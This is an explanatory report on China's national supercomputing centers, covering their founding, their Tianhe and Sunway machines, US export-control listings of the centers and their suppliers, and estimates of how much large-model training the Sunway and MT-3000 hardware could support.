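# China's national supercomputing centers and their role in AI training

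## What the national supercomputing centers are and what training a model requires

China's national supercomputing centers are public computing facilities designated by the central government and usually run by a city, province, university or research institute. The first, in Tianjin, was approved in 2009, and others followed in Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou, Wuxi, Zhengzhou, Kunshan and Chengdu. Scientists and engineers use the machines mostly for simulation, from weather forecasts to the behavior of molecules. Several have ranked as the fastest in the world.

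Training a large AI model also requires a huge amount of arithmetic, but simulation and training need different things from a machine. The rankings may therefore overstate how much the centers add to the computing power that Chinese developers can rent from commercial clouds.

### How a center comes into being

The Zhengzhou center is the best documented. The Ministry of Science and Technology approved its construction in April 2019, Zhengzhou University did most of the building, and in early 2021 the ministry accepted the result and admitted the center to the national series, according to Zhengzhou University's *Zhengzhou National Super-computing Center officially approved* (2021). "National" is thus a status that a ministry gives to a largely local project.

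National bodies, local governments and universities also share the funding and management of the centers. Guangdong province, the city of Guangzhou, Sun Yat-sen University and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a military university that designs supercomputers, founded the Guangzhou center with the ministry's support, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center*. The ministry, Jiangsu province and the city of Wuxi shared the investment in the Wuxi center, which Tsinghua University operates. The city and the university agreed in March 2016 to build it, according to China Daily's *Wuxi and Tsinghua University pledge further cooperation* (2016). Tianjin's center has a governing council with members from NUDT and the local development zones. Provinces also pay for software and applications. Henan put 43.1 million yuan into the first 13 projects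 at Zhengzhou, according to Zhengzhou University's *The First Science and Technology Project for Innovation Ecosystem Construction* (2021).

The table lists the first seven centers in the order they joined the series; Xinhua's *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (2019) gives the order of the first six. Where an opening date is unclear, the table gives the nearest firm date. One PFLOP/s is 10^15 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers) per second. One EFLOP/s, the threshold of "exascale", is 1,000 PFLOP/s.

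| City | Operator | Main machine | Processor | Opening date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianjin | Council of NUDT and local-government members | Tianhe-3 (probable; see below), after Tianhe-1A | MT-3000 | Approved May 2009 |
| Shenzhen | The center, with its cloud arm | LineShine | LX2 | November 2011 |
| Jinan | Shandong Computer Science Center | Sunway BlueLight | SW1600 | 2011 |
| Changsha | Hunan University | Tianhe-1A variant | Intel Xeon with Nvidia GPUs | Construction began November 2010 |
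| Guangzhou | Sun Yat-sen University, NUDT, province and city | Tianhe Xingyi, after Tianhe-2A | Domestic multicore chip, model undisclosed | 2014 |
| Wuxi | Tsinghua University | Sunway TaihuLight | SW26010 | June 2016 |
| Zhengzhou | Zhengzhou University | Songshan, planned at 100 PFLOP/s | Hygon CPUs and accelerators | Passed inspection December 2020 |

Kunshan became the eighth center in 2020. The centers are not entirely separate. Lu Yutong, who led the design of LineShine, directs both the Shenzhen and Guangzhou centers, according to Shenzhen Government Online.

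Outsiders get time on the machines by project or by purchase. In a 2023 procurement notice, reprinted by the trade publication The Next Platform, a buyer sought 360,000 node-hours on Tianjin's newer Tianhe system to test software for wind-field calculations. (A node is one server of the machine, so this would occupy 1,000 nodes for 15 days.) In Wuxi, the wind-power company Envision used TaihuLight to site turbines, and a film studio park used it for post-production. Both examples come from China Daily's *Supercomputing center benefits 12m projects* (2019), which also credits the machine with over 12 million projects since December 2015. Four years later, Yang (2023), in *织密算网 超算接入“寻常百姓家”可期*, a newspaper report from inside the machine room, counted a little over 1,000 projects. The larger number probably counts individual computing jobs. Ma (2023), in *国家超算广州中心发布新一代国产超算系统*, reported the Guangzhou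 center director's statement that its users had grown from about 300 to more than 300,000 in ten years, but a registered user may run one small job a year or none.

### Neighbors that look similar

Reports about Chinese computing power also cover three other kinds of facility, sometimes in the same cities as the national centers. Commercial cloud companies such as Alibaba buy accelerator cards (processor boards, such as GPUs, built for many parallel calculations) to rent out and to train their own models. State-controlled telecom operators run a similar business. China Telecom's cloud division has one of its two national pools of ten thousand cards in the Wuqing district of Tianjin, according to Tianyi Cloud's *翼”起向未来!天翼云亮相2024世界智能产业博览会!* (2024). That pool is separate from the city's national supercomputing center, though a headline about "Tianjin's AI computing power" could refer to either.

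City-backed AI computing centers are the easiest to confuse with the national ones. A city government, or a company it owns, pays for a hall of accelerator cards and rents time on them to local firms and universities. Both kinds of center are publicly owned, but a city center does not need the ministry to admit it to the national series, and its hardware is intended for AI from the start.

Supercomputing in China has begun to overlap with cloud and AI computing. Shenzhen's center also operates as the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center, according to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on large machines. In 2024, TEDA, the administration of Tianjin's development zone, announced a regional network that would combine the Tianjin center's supercomputing with AI computing. In Zhengzhou, a new accelerator cluster is at the core node of the National Supercomputing Internet,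 a state-backed platform for renting capacity at many sites, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). This cluster is separate from the university-run center's own machine, so adding the two together would overstate the center's capacity.

### From Tianhe-1A to exascale

The early Chinese record-holders ran on American chips. NUDT's Tianhe-1A, which went to Tianjin in 2010, had 7,168 nodes, each with two Intel processors and one Nvidia GPU. The Next Platform puts its peak speed at 4.7 PFLOP/s in FP64, the 64-bit number format that simulation relies on. It sustained 2.57 PFLOP/s on High Performance Linpack (HPL), the FP64 benchmark used for the twice-yearly TOP500 ranking, and took first place.

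Tianhe-2 followed in 2013 with 16,000 nodes and Intel's Xeon Phi accelerators. Guangzhou Daily's *全球最快超级计算机落户广州* (2013) gave its speed as 54.9 PFLOP/s at peak and 33.9 sustained, and reported that the machine would move to Guangzhou that October. It led six consecutive TOP500 lists. After the US government cut off the supply of Xeon Phi chips, NUDT designed its own accelerator, the Matrix-2000, and put it into the same basic system. TOP500 lists the upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, at 61.4 PFLOP/s on HPL and 100.7 at peak.

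TaihuLight, from a separate line of machines called Sunway, made a larger break from earlier machines in 2016. It has 40,960 Chinese-designed SW26010 processors, with 260 cores each, and no accelerator cards. It ranked first on four TOP500 lists. It was still 30th in November 2026, according to TOP500's *National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi*. According to a visitor's account published by the Wuxi government (2026), the hardware has not changed since the launch.

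To reach exascale, China backed designs from the Tianhe, Sunway and Sugon teams and had prototypes of all three running before it committed to full machines, according to TOP500's *China Reveals Third Exascale Prototype*. The official targets included a peak of 1 EFLOP/s and at least 10 petabytes of memory, according to TOP500's *China Spills Details on Exascale Prototypes*. By 2021, the Sunway line had produced the exascale system New Sunway, often called OceanLight, and the Tianhe line had produced Tianhe-3. The Sugon machine for Shenzhen was delayed, and Shenzhen eventually got LineShine, a different design that entered the TOP500 at number one in June 2026.

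### Where New Sunway and Tianhe-3 stand

Neither New Sunway nor Tianhe-3 has appeared on the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* notes that outsiders know them mainly from scientific papers, many of them entries for the Gordon Bell Prize, the main award in supercomputing. Such papers describe processors in detail but often omit the machine's location.

New Sunway's tie to the Wuxi center is well supported, but its physical location is uncertain. Most English-language coverage, including The Next Platform's, puts the machine in Wuxi, and Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Exascale Supercomputer with 19.2 Million Cores* credits the Wuxi center with building it. The center also took part in the quantum-circuit simulation on New Sunway that won the Gordon Bell Prize in 2021, according to the Wuxi government (2021). However, a center can build or use a machine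 in another city. An older version of Lockwood's *New Sunway* notes gave the location as Wuxi, but the current version gives "(maybe) Qingdao", a port city some 500 kilometers to the north.

The machine's size is better established. Lockwood collects three node counts from the literature, between 107,136 and 107,520, and favors the highest because it fills exactly 105 cabinets of 1,024 nodes. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives 102,400. The spread is about 5%, too small to matter for any estimate of AI capacity. There is also little doubt that most of the machine works, because Tom's Hardware's *China's supercomputer breakthrough uses 37 million processor cores* describes a chemistry calculation that would have needed about 95,000 nodes at 390 cores each.

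The confusion about Tianhe-3 comes from a second system, Tianhe Xingyi, which the Guangzhou center launched in December 2023 without releasing its specifications. The Next Platform concluded that Xingyi was Tianhe-3. It estimated from a rumored HPL speed of 1.57 EFLOP/s that the machine had 160,000 MT-3000 processors, the chip that NUDT had described in 2022. Lockwood also treats Xingyi and Tianhe-3 as the same machine.

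The evidence for two machines is better. Launch reports said that Xingyi doubled Tianhe-2's performance, which The Next Platform attributed to a translation error. But the center's deputy director told Asia Times that Xingyi had about five times the general computing power of Tianhe-2A, and even five times that machine's entire peak would be half an EFLOP/s. Data Center Dynamics' *China unveils Tianhe Xingyi supercomputer* treated the two systems as separate at the time. The 2023 procurement notice stated that only the Tianjin center could offer MT-3000 nodes. GMT8 Press' *Tianjin releases Ultra-Intelligence Number Three Hundred Billion Trillion-Level Fusion Device Platform* (2026), which is badly translated, names Tianhe-3 as the Tianjin center's system. Tianhe-3 is much more likely to be in Tianjin.

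Tianhe-3's size remains uncertain. In 2021, David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, gave its performance as 1.7 EFLOP/s at peak and 1.3 on HPL, and named an older processor, according to Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers*. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a study of reactor steel that ran on both exascale systems, reports 1.6 EFLOP/s in FP64 from "more than 110,000" MT-3000 nodes of up to 11.5 TFLOP/s (10^12 operations per second) each. Reaching 1.6 EFLOP/s would take about 139,000 such nodes, so these figures do not quite agree. The study's own runs used at most 8,192 Tianhe-3 nodes, so they did not test the whole machine.

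### Number formats, speed and the movement of data

All of the speeds so far are for FP64. A computer stores a decimal number as a sign, an exponent that sets the range and a fraction that sets the precision. FP64 uses 11 bits for the exponent and 52 for the fraction, which a simulation needs because small rounding errors can grow over millions of time steps. FP32 uses half as many bits in total. Training needs less precision because each step uses a random sample of text and is noisy anyway. Large-model training therefore usually does most of its arithmetic in a 16-bit format, either FP16, which has a 5-bit exponent and a 10-bit fraction, or BF16, which keeps the 8-bit exponent of FP32 and cuts the fraction to 7 bits. BF16 is less precise but safer, because very small values can round to zero in FP16 unless the programmer scales them up first.

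Processors also calculate faster with shorter number formats. A New Sunway processor peaks at 13.8 TFLOP/s in FP64 and 55.3 TFLOP/s in FP16, according to the flame-simulation paper. An "exascale" label without a number format can therefore be off by a factor of four as a measure of peak speed for AI.

A computer's peak speed is its number of arithmetic units times the operations each performs per clock cycle times the clock rate. Sustained speed is the speed a program actually reaches, which varies widely between programs. TaihuLight has a peak of 125.4 PFLOP/s and reaches 93 PFLOP/s, or 74% of peak, on the HPL benchmark. On HPCG, a benchmark closer to many real simulations, it reaches 0.371 PFLOP/s, about 0.3% of peak, according to a comparison in Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026).

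Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data from its memory, explains much of that gap. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations on 3n² numbers (two matrices in, one out), which is n/3 operations per byte in a 16-bit format. When n is 6,000, the processor does 2,000 operations for every byte it moves, so its arithmetic units stay busy. Adding two lists of numbers takes only one operation for every six bytes, so the units are mostly idle. HPL is more like matrix multiplication, and HPCG is more like adding lists. Training is mostly large matrix multiplication, which puts it nearer to HPL, but some parts of it are more like adding lists.

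The interconnect is the network between nodes. Its layout matters as well as its bandwidth, because designers often save money by giving distant groups of nodes lower-bandwidth links than nearby nodes. An atmospheric simulation tolerates this fairly well, since each patch of air exchanges data mainly with the patches next to it. This is a bigger problem for training, because every copy of the model has to stay synchronized with every other copy.

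### One training step

A language model might have 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and train on batches of 4 million tokens (word fragments). The machine splits each batch among several copies of the model, each spread over a group of nodes.

In the forward pass, which comes first, each copy of the model runs its tokens through the layers, multiplies them by the parameters and predicts the next token at every position. The pass takes about 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. It needs fast 16-bit arithmetic above all. It also fills memory, because the nodes must keep intermediate results for later. When one copy spans many nodes, the nodes send partial results over the interconnect between layers.

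In the backward pass, the machine compares the predictions with the real text and works back through the layers to find the gradient, which is how much the error would change with a small change in each parameter. Each layer requires two matrix multiplications of the same size as the one in the forward pass, one for the gradient of its parameters and one for the signal to the layer below. This takes about 4 FLOPs per parameter per token.

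The copies then exchange gradients. Each copy has computed its gradients from different text, and these must be averaged before any copy can update its parameters. At 16 bits, the gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 gigabytes, and each copy usually sends and receives nearly twice that amount. The exchange involves almost no arithmetic, so its speed depends on the interconnect. Programmers try to reduce the delay by sending the gradients of the last layers while the backward pass is still computing those of the earlier ones.

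The step ends with an update by the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into new parameter values. For each parameter, the optimizer usually keeps an FP32 copy and two running averages. Together with the 16-bit parameters and gradients, this takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for each full set. The machine reads and rewrites most of this data but performs only a few operations per number, so memory bandwidth limits the speed of the update. A long run repeats the whole step, with a new batch each time, hundreds of thousands of times or more.

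### Counting the arithmetic

Adding the passes gives the standard estimate for a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token:

C = 6ND

C is the total number of FLOPs, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula is good enough for a rough estimate, but it omits some of the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of the text, and any repeated computation done to save memory. If the 70-billion-parameter model trains on 15 trillion tokens, C is 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs.

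Training time also depends on model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of a machine's peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the formula counts. On a machine that peaks at 1 EFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, the job would take the entire machine about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds, or six months, at an MFU of 40%. At 10% it would take two years. A shared public machine with a queue of weather and materials projects could set aside six months for one job only with difficulty, and could not set aside two years.

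Many recent large models use a mixture-of-experts design rather than a dense one. This design replaces some layers with many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small routing network sends each token to a few of them. The other experts do no arithmetic for that token, so N in the formula has to be the number of active parameters. Training a model with 1 trillion total parameters and 32 billion active ones on the same 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOPs, less than half as much as the dense 70-billion-parameter model. Using the full trillion for N would give a figure about 31 times too high, an easy mistake to make when a center announces that it has trained a "trillion-parameter model".

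A mixture-of-experts model saves only arithmetic. The machine must still store all one trillion parameters and their optimizer data, about 16 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. It must also send tokens to the nodes that hold their experts and back, in every mixture-of-experts layer and in both the forward and backward passes. Training such a model therefore depends less on the processors and more on memory and the interconnect.

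## US trade listings and the processors the centers turned to

A center's memory, interconnect and 16-bit speed depend on which parts it can buy, and US law has narrowed that choice since 2015. Seven of the national centers are on the Entity List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains. Anyone supplying a listed organization with hardware, software or technical data covered by US export rules needs a license first.

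A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. The committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organization acts against US security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It can add an organization by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

### The listings of 2015, 2019 and 2021

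Three actions put the seven centers and the main designers of their machines on the list.

| Effective date | Organizations | Stated reason | License policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 18, 2015 | NUDT; the Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin centers | American processors in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and suspected nuclear weapons work | Case-by-case review |
| June 24, 2019 | Sugon; three Hygon companies; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Exascale development with military customers or owners; ownership ties to Sugon | Presumption of denial |
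| April 8, 2021 | The Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou centers; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center; Sunway Microelectronics; Phytium | Buying American items to support China's military, its modernization or its weapons programs | Presumption of denial |

The 2015 action concerned Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which NUDT had built with American processors and boards. US officials believed that China used both machines in "nuclear explosive activities", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015). That legal category covers weapons work from research and design to testing. The notice contains no evidence for the belief. Officials would consider each license application for the Chinese organizations on its merits, while the seven people and companies from Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates in the same notice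 faced a presumption of denial.

By 2019 US concern had widened from two machines to China's whole exascale program. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) identified Sugon, the Jiangnan Institute and NUDT as the leaders of that program. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers. The Jiangnan Institute, which developed the Sunway machines, belonged to a research institute of the Chinese military's General Staff. The bureau listed the Hygon companies because Sugon held a majority of the parent company, Higon, which held stakes in two chip companies in Chengdu.

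Since 2015, NUDT had bought goods under another version of its name, using four addresses that were not on the list. In the 2019 action, the bureau also added that name and those addresses to NUDT's entry and adopted a presumption of denial for licenses to supply the university. The purchases show that NUDT still wanted foreign parts after it had begun to replace them.

The reason for the 2021 listings is much vaguer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021) gives the same reason for all seven organizations: they had bought American items and were involved in activities supporting China's military, its modernization "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction. It doesn't describe any machine or calculation, so the Wuxi center could have been listed for weapons research or for having an ordinary military customer. Three of the seven organizations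 design processors. Phytium's chips go into Tianhe systems, and the other two work on the Sunway line.

For AI training, the breadth of the license requirement matters more than the stated reasons for the listings, because it covers every item under US export rules, however slow or old. An unlisted commercial cloud company can legally buy an accelerator card that falls below the US performance limits for China, but a listed center needs a license for the same card. A Chinese reseller supplying the card to the center also needs one.

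### The October 2022 rule for supercomputers

The Entity List restricts exports to particular buyers. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a rule restricting exports for use in supercomputers, even if their owners are not on the list. The rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 PFLOP/s in FP64, or at least 200 PFLOP/s in FP32, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters) or less. That space would hold 400 racks of the size in the bureau's example.

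A system can qualify as a supercomputer on either its FP64 or its FP32 speed, regardless of benchmark results. The original Tianhe-2 would not have qualified, while the upgraded Tianhe-2A is just above the threshold. A little over seven of New Sunway's 105 cabinets would qualify on their own. The definition has no threshold for the 16-bit formats used in training, so an AI cluster counts as a supercomputer only if its FP64 or FP32 speed is high enough.

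The product categories the rule covers include many kinds of chips, computers and components. A seller needs a license for any product in these categories if it knows that the product will go into a supercomputer in China or will help someone develop, operate, maintain or repair one. No exemption applies, and officials start from a presumption of denial. Even a replacement part that could otherwise go to China without a license would need one. The bureau expected only five more license applications a year from this rule, against 1,600 from its new controls on advanced chips, probably because it assumed that most sellers would give up these sales.

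The rule also covers chips made outside the United States. A processor designed in Shanghai and made in Taiwan, with no American parts, still comes under US rules if it is the "direct product" of certain American technology or software, or if the factory or a major piece of equipment in it is such a product. Nearly all advanced chip factories use American equipment, so the second condition is easy to meet.

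The controls apply only if the chip's origin and destination both match. The 2022 action covered three cases: advanced computing chips going to China, parts for any supercomputer in China, and deals involving 28 organizations marked "footnote 4" on the Entity List. The 28 include all seven listed centers, NUDT, Sugon, the Hygon companies, the Jiangnan Institute and the three chip designers from 2021. For them, the license requirement also covers items that will help make any part they produce, buy or order, so ordering through an intermediary does not avoid it. The bureau explained that ordinary export controls would miss the many supercomputer parts that are based on American technology but made abroad.

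The same action ended the milder treatment of the first three centers, Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. More than seven years after they were listed, they moved from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial.

### Later listings and the position in late 2026

After 2022, the United States mostly listed companies and institutes linked to the centers. In March 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (2023) added Inspur Group, a large server maker, and the National Research Center for Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, which developed TaihuLight. The National Research Center shares its address, 1 Yinbai Road in Wuxi, with the Wuxi supercomputing center, according to eCFR's *Control Policy*, the US government's continuously updated text of its export regulations.

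In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security turned to suppliers. Its *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) covers six Inspur subsidiaries, for helping to build supercomputers for military use, and four companies that had helped to develop exascale machines: Nettrix, Suma Technology, Suma-USI Electronics and Henan Dingxin. The four had also supplied Sugon with manufacturing capacity. All ten face a "policy of denial", which is stricter than a presumption of denial. The same notice lists the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, for developing large AI models and advanced chips for defense. This listing is the only one of these actions against a developer of large models.

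As of July 2026, the eCFR still listed all seven centers and NUDT under footnote 4 with a presumption of denial. It did not list a national supercomputing center in Kunshan or Chengdu. Those two can therefore buy some items the other seven cannot, unless their operators are listed under different names. The 2022 rule would still restrict parts for any machine at either center above the speed thresholds.

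Subsidiaries are another gap. In September 2025 the bureau extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed organizations, but suspended the change that November. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027. Until then, a company that a listed center owns is not automatically covered. (The Shenzhen center's cloud arm is covered anyway, because the Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center appears in the entry as an alias.)

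Under the newest rule, sellers have needed a license since November 19, 2026 to supply advanced computing items to data centers outside China that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad what they cannot import, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explains. If it works, Chinese developers will need more capacity at home and the national centers could gain users, but the rule is too new for any evidence of that.

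### The blocked upgrade of Tianhe-2

Tianhe-2 is the clearest case of US controls changing a machine. Each original node had two Intel Xeon processors and three Xeon Phi accelerators. NUDT planned a 2015 upgrade, also with Intel chips, that would nearly double the machine's peak performance to about 100 PFLOP/s.

In August 2014 the Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a license to ship Xeon and Xeon Phi chips for certain Chinese supercomputer projects, which Intel supplied through Inspur. Intel applied for one, but the department refused, as Intel confirmed the following April. The department then put NUDT and the three centers on the Entity List in February 2015. The listing attracted little attention until April, when a trade publication, citing an unnamed source, reported a ban on Intel's sales. *Four Chinese Supercomputing Orgs Named* (2015, anonymous repost) connected that report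 to the February notice.

In July 2015 NUDT presented its alternative, the Matrix-2000, at a supercomputing conference in Frankfurt. Each node of the finished Tianhe-2A has two of these accelerators in place of three Xeon Phis. The system entered the TOP500 in June 2018 with a peak almost exactly at the original goal. It reaches 61% of its peak on HPL, compared with 62% for the Intel version.

The refusal probably delayed NUDT by two or three years, but the upgrade reached its planned speed. The upgraded machine still used Intel Xeon processors, so it was not fully Chinese. Intel had license problems six months before the listing, so the listing formalized and widened an existing restriction.

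### Did the listings cause the move to Chinese processors?

China developed Tianhe's accelerators largely in response to US sanctions. Many accounts explain the country's domestic supercomputer chips this way, but that explanation is mostly wrong for Sunway.

Sunway BlueLight was running on Chinese processors in 2011, more than three years before the first of these listings in 2015. TaihuLight opened 16 months after that listing, but work on its SW26010 processor had almost certainly begun earlier, since a new processor usually takes several years to design and manufacture. The United States did not list any Sunway organization in 2015. It added the Jiangnan Institute in 2019 and the Wuxi center in 2021, five years after TaihuLight opened.

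US limits on selling fast computers to China are much older than 2015, and a military institute would plausibly have expected more of them. The long-running risk of being cut off may be why China paid for the Sunway line in the first place. In this version of the sanctions explanation, the listings themselves played no role in starting the program.

The case that US restrictions caused a switch to Chinese chips is much stronger for Tianhe. NUDT had chosen American accelerators for two machines in a row and planned to buy more, but changed course when it could not get them. It already designed its own FeiTeng processors, which both Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 used for supporting tasks. Without that experience, developing a replacement within a few years would have been much harder. The US refusal led NUDT to use Chinese chips for the main computation sooner than it had planned.

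Hygon's "domestic" CPUs use the x86 instruction set and descend from a design that the American company AMD licensed to joint ventures with Hygon's parent. The 2019 listing therefore hit a Chinese supplier that depended on American technology. Zhengzhou's Hygon-based machine passed inspection four months before the center itself was listed, so the center's listing cannot explain its choice of chips. The loss of AMD's help may have contributed to the delay of Sugon's exascale machine for Shenzhen, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

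The listings probably restrict the centers more now than in 2015, when a center could still hope for a license. Since 2022, seven centers have had little prospect of buying foreign accelerators legally, so any new large machine they build has to use Chinese designs or existing stock.

### Who makes the chips

Processors designed in China may be manufactured elsewhere, because most processor companies pay a contract manufacturer, or foundry, to produce their chips. The export notices identify the designers but not the foundries. For one of the Hygon companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned production "including design and/or manufacturing", which leaves open whether the company makes anything itself.

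In April 2021, the same week the Commerce Department listed Phytium, The Washington Post reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, made Phytium's chips and that Phytium had designed them with American software. The foreign-product rule of 2022 was meant to stop exactly this arrangement.

Since October 2022, a foundry abroad that uses American equipment has needed a US license to make a processor for Phytium, the Sunway designers or any listed center, and would expect a refusal. Foundries in Taiwan and South Korea have a lot to lose by ignoring this rule, so the centers' newer processors most likely come from mainland China. SMIC, the country's largest foundry, is the obvious candidate. The chips could also have been made abroad before the rule took effect, or ordered through companies that hide the real customer. New Sunway and Tianhe-3 both date from around 2021, before the rule, so it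 can't be used to infer where their original processors were made.

Later rules make it harder to place hidden orders with foundries. According to Morrison Foerster, foundries must now presume that an advanced chip is subject to the strictest controls unless its designer has US approval or the foundry can show otherwise, and the November 2026 rule gives foundries fewer ways to show this.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule also restricts production in mainland China. Suppliers need a license to provide American items to Chinese factories that make logic chips at 16/14 nanometers or below, which includes modern processors. The companies that make China's AI accelerators need the same advanced production lines. If the centers' processors do come from mainland factories, a large new supercomputer competes for manufacturing capacity with the accelerators that commercial clouds want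 to buy.

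## Sunway and Tianhe hardware measured against the needs of training

New Sunway runs on the SW26010-Pro processor and Tianhe-3 on the MT-3000. Both were designed for simulation but can also do a lot of 16-bit arithmetic. They have much less memory bandwidth than GPUs, and programmers have to manage by hand many things that a GPU's software does automatically.

### The SW26010-Pro

A New Sunway node is a single SW26010-Pro processor with 390 cores in six core groups. Each group has one managing core, which hands out work and handles communication, and 64 computing cores in an 8-by-8 grid. Each group also has its own 16 GB of DDR4, the ordinary server memory of the late 2010s, which it reads at 51.2 GB/s. In total, the node has 96 GB of memory and 307.2 GB/s of bandwidth. *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* (Liu, Liu et al., 2021), the prize-winning quantum-circuit simulation paper, calls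 this memory "relatively modest" next to the machine's computing power.

Each computing core also has 256 KB of local memory on the chip, or 96 MB across all 384 cores. Local memory is much faster than DDR4, but the program has to copy data in before using it and copy the results out afterwards, which a cache does automatically. *Bridging the Gap between Deep Learning and Frustrated Quantum Spin System* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that cores in the same group can read one another's local memory directly and that a ring network connects the six groups. The paper also reports that programmers can set part of the local memory to work as a cache, which makes some programs easier to write.

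Between the Sunway SW26010 and the SW26010-Pro, arithmetic speed grew more than memory bandwidth. TaihuLight's SW26010 peaks at about 3.1 TFLOP/s in FP64 and has 136 GB/s of bandwidth, according to *swCaffe* (2019), which describes an early attempt to train neural networks on that machine. The SW26010-Pro has 4.5 times the FP64 speed (13.824 TFLOP/s) but only 2.3 times the bandwidth.

The chip reaches 55.296 TFLOP/s in FP16, four times its FP64 speed. *Validating quantum-supremacy experiments with exact and fast tensor network contraction* (2022) reports about 14 TFLOP/s in FP32, so FP32 is no faster than FP64. Training programs usually keep some sensitive steps in FP32, and on this chip those steps run at a quarter of the FP16 speed.

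With 107,520 nodes, New Sunway's theoretical FP16 peak is

107,520 × 55.296 TFLOP/s ≈ 5.9 EFLOP/s

The lower count of 102,400 nodes gives 5.7 EFLOP/s. At 5.9 EFLOP/s, training the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take the whole machine about a month at an MFU of 40%, or four months at 10%.

Liu and colleagues sustained 4.4 EFLOP/s on the machine, or 74% of its FP16 peak, using a mixture of FP32 and FP16 on all 107,520 nodes. Their calculation consisted mostly of large multiplications, as training does, but they could split it into pieces that nodes worked on almost independently. Training can't be split this way because the copies of the model have to exchange gradients at every step.

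### The MT-3000

The MT-3000 combines a small conventional processor and a large accelerator on one chip. Its general-purpose zone has 16 CPU cores, which run Linux and manage the work. The acceleration zone has four clusters (some papers call each cluster a zone), each with 24 control cores that drive 16 accelerator cores each. *Programming Bare-Metal Accelerators with Heterogeneous Threading Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a paper by the chip's developers at NUDT, lists 1,536 accelerator cores in total. The 16 accelerator cores under each control core execute the same instruction at the same time.

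Each cluster has several levels of memory:

| Memory | Size | Which cores share it |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar memory | 64 KB | One control core |
| Array memory | 768 KB | The 16 accelerator cores under one control core |
| Global shared memory | 6 MB | The whole cluster |
| High-bandwidth shared memory | 48 MB | The whole cluster |
| DDR4 | 32 GB | The whole cluster |

An accelerator core on the MT-3000 cannot access another cluster's memory, so the CPU cores have to move data between clusters. *RATrain* (2026), which presents a system for training language models on the chip, gives the transfer speed as about 3.7 GB/s. At that speed, the 67 MB of intermediate results for 4,096 tokens in a model 8,192 numbers wide take 18 milliseconds to transfer. The chip's four clusters therefore act like small separate machines on a slow network when a program splits a layer between them.

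The accelerator cores support FP16, FP32 and FP64. Fang and colleagues do not list BF16, so programmers would probably have to use FP16 and scale up small gradients.

The MT-3000's published FP16 speed is probably too low by a factor of two. *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (Lu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 32.4 TFLOP/s, and *RATrain* gives the equivalent 8.1 TFLOP/s per cluster at 1.8 GHz. But each cluster has 384 accelerator cores with three multiply-and-add units each, and each unit can apparently handle four FP16 numbers at once. At 1.8 GHz, that makes 8.3 trillion multiply-and-add pairs per second. Chipmakers normally count each pair as two operations, but Lu and colleagues seem to count it as one, since their formula for matrix multiplication has half the usual number of operations. By the usual convention, the chip would reach about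 65 TFLOP/s in FP16, slightly more than the SW26010-Pro. Lu and colleagues' comparisons with Nvidia GPUs, whose speeds follow the usual convention, would then understate the MT-3000's speed by half.

### Reconciling the figures for Tianhe-3

*Unfolding an Atomistic World* reports an FP64 peak of 1.6 EFLOP/s for Tianhe-3, about a quarter more than 110,000 nodes would reach at 11.5 TFLOP/s each. One possible explanation is that the study's "more than 110,000" nodes is a loose lower bound.

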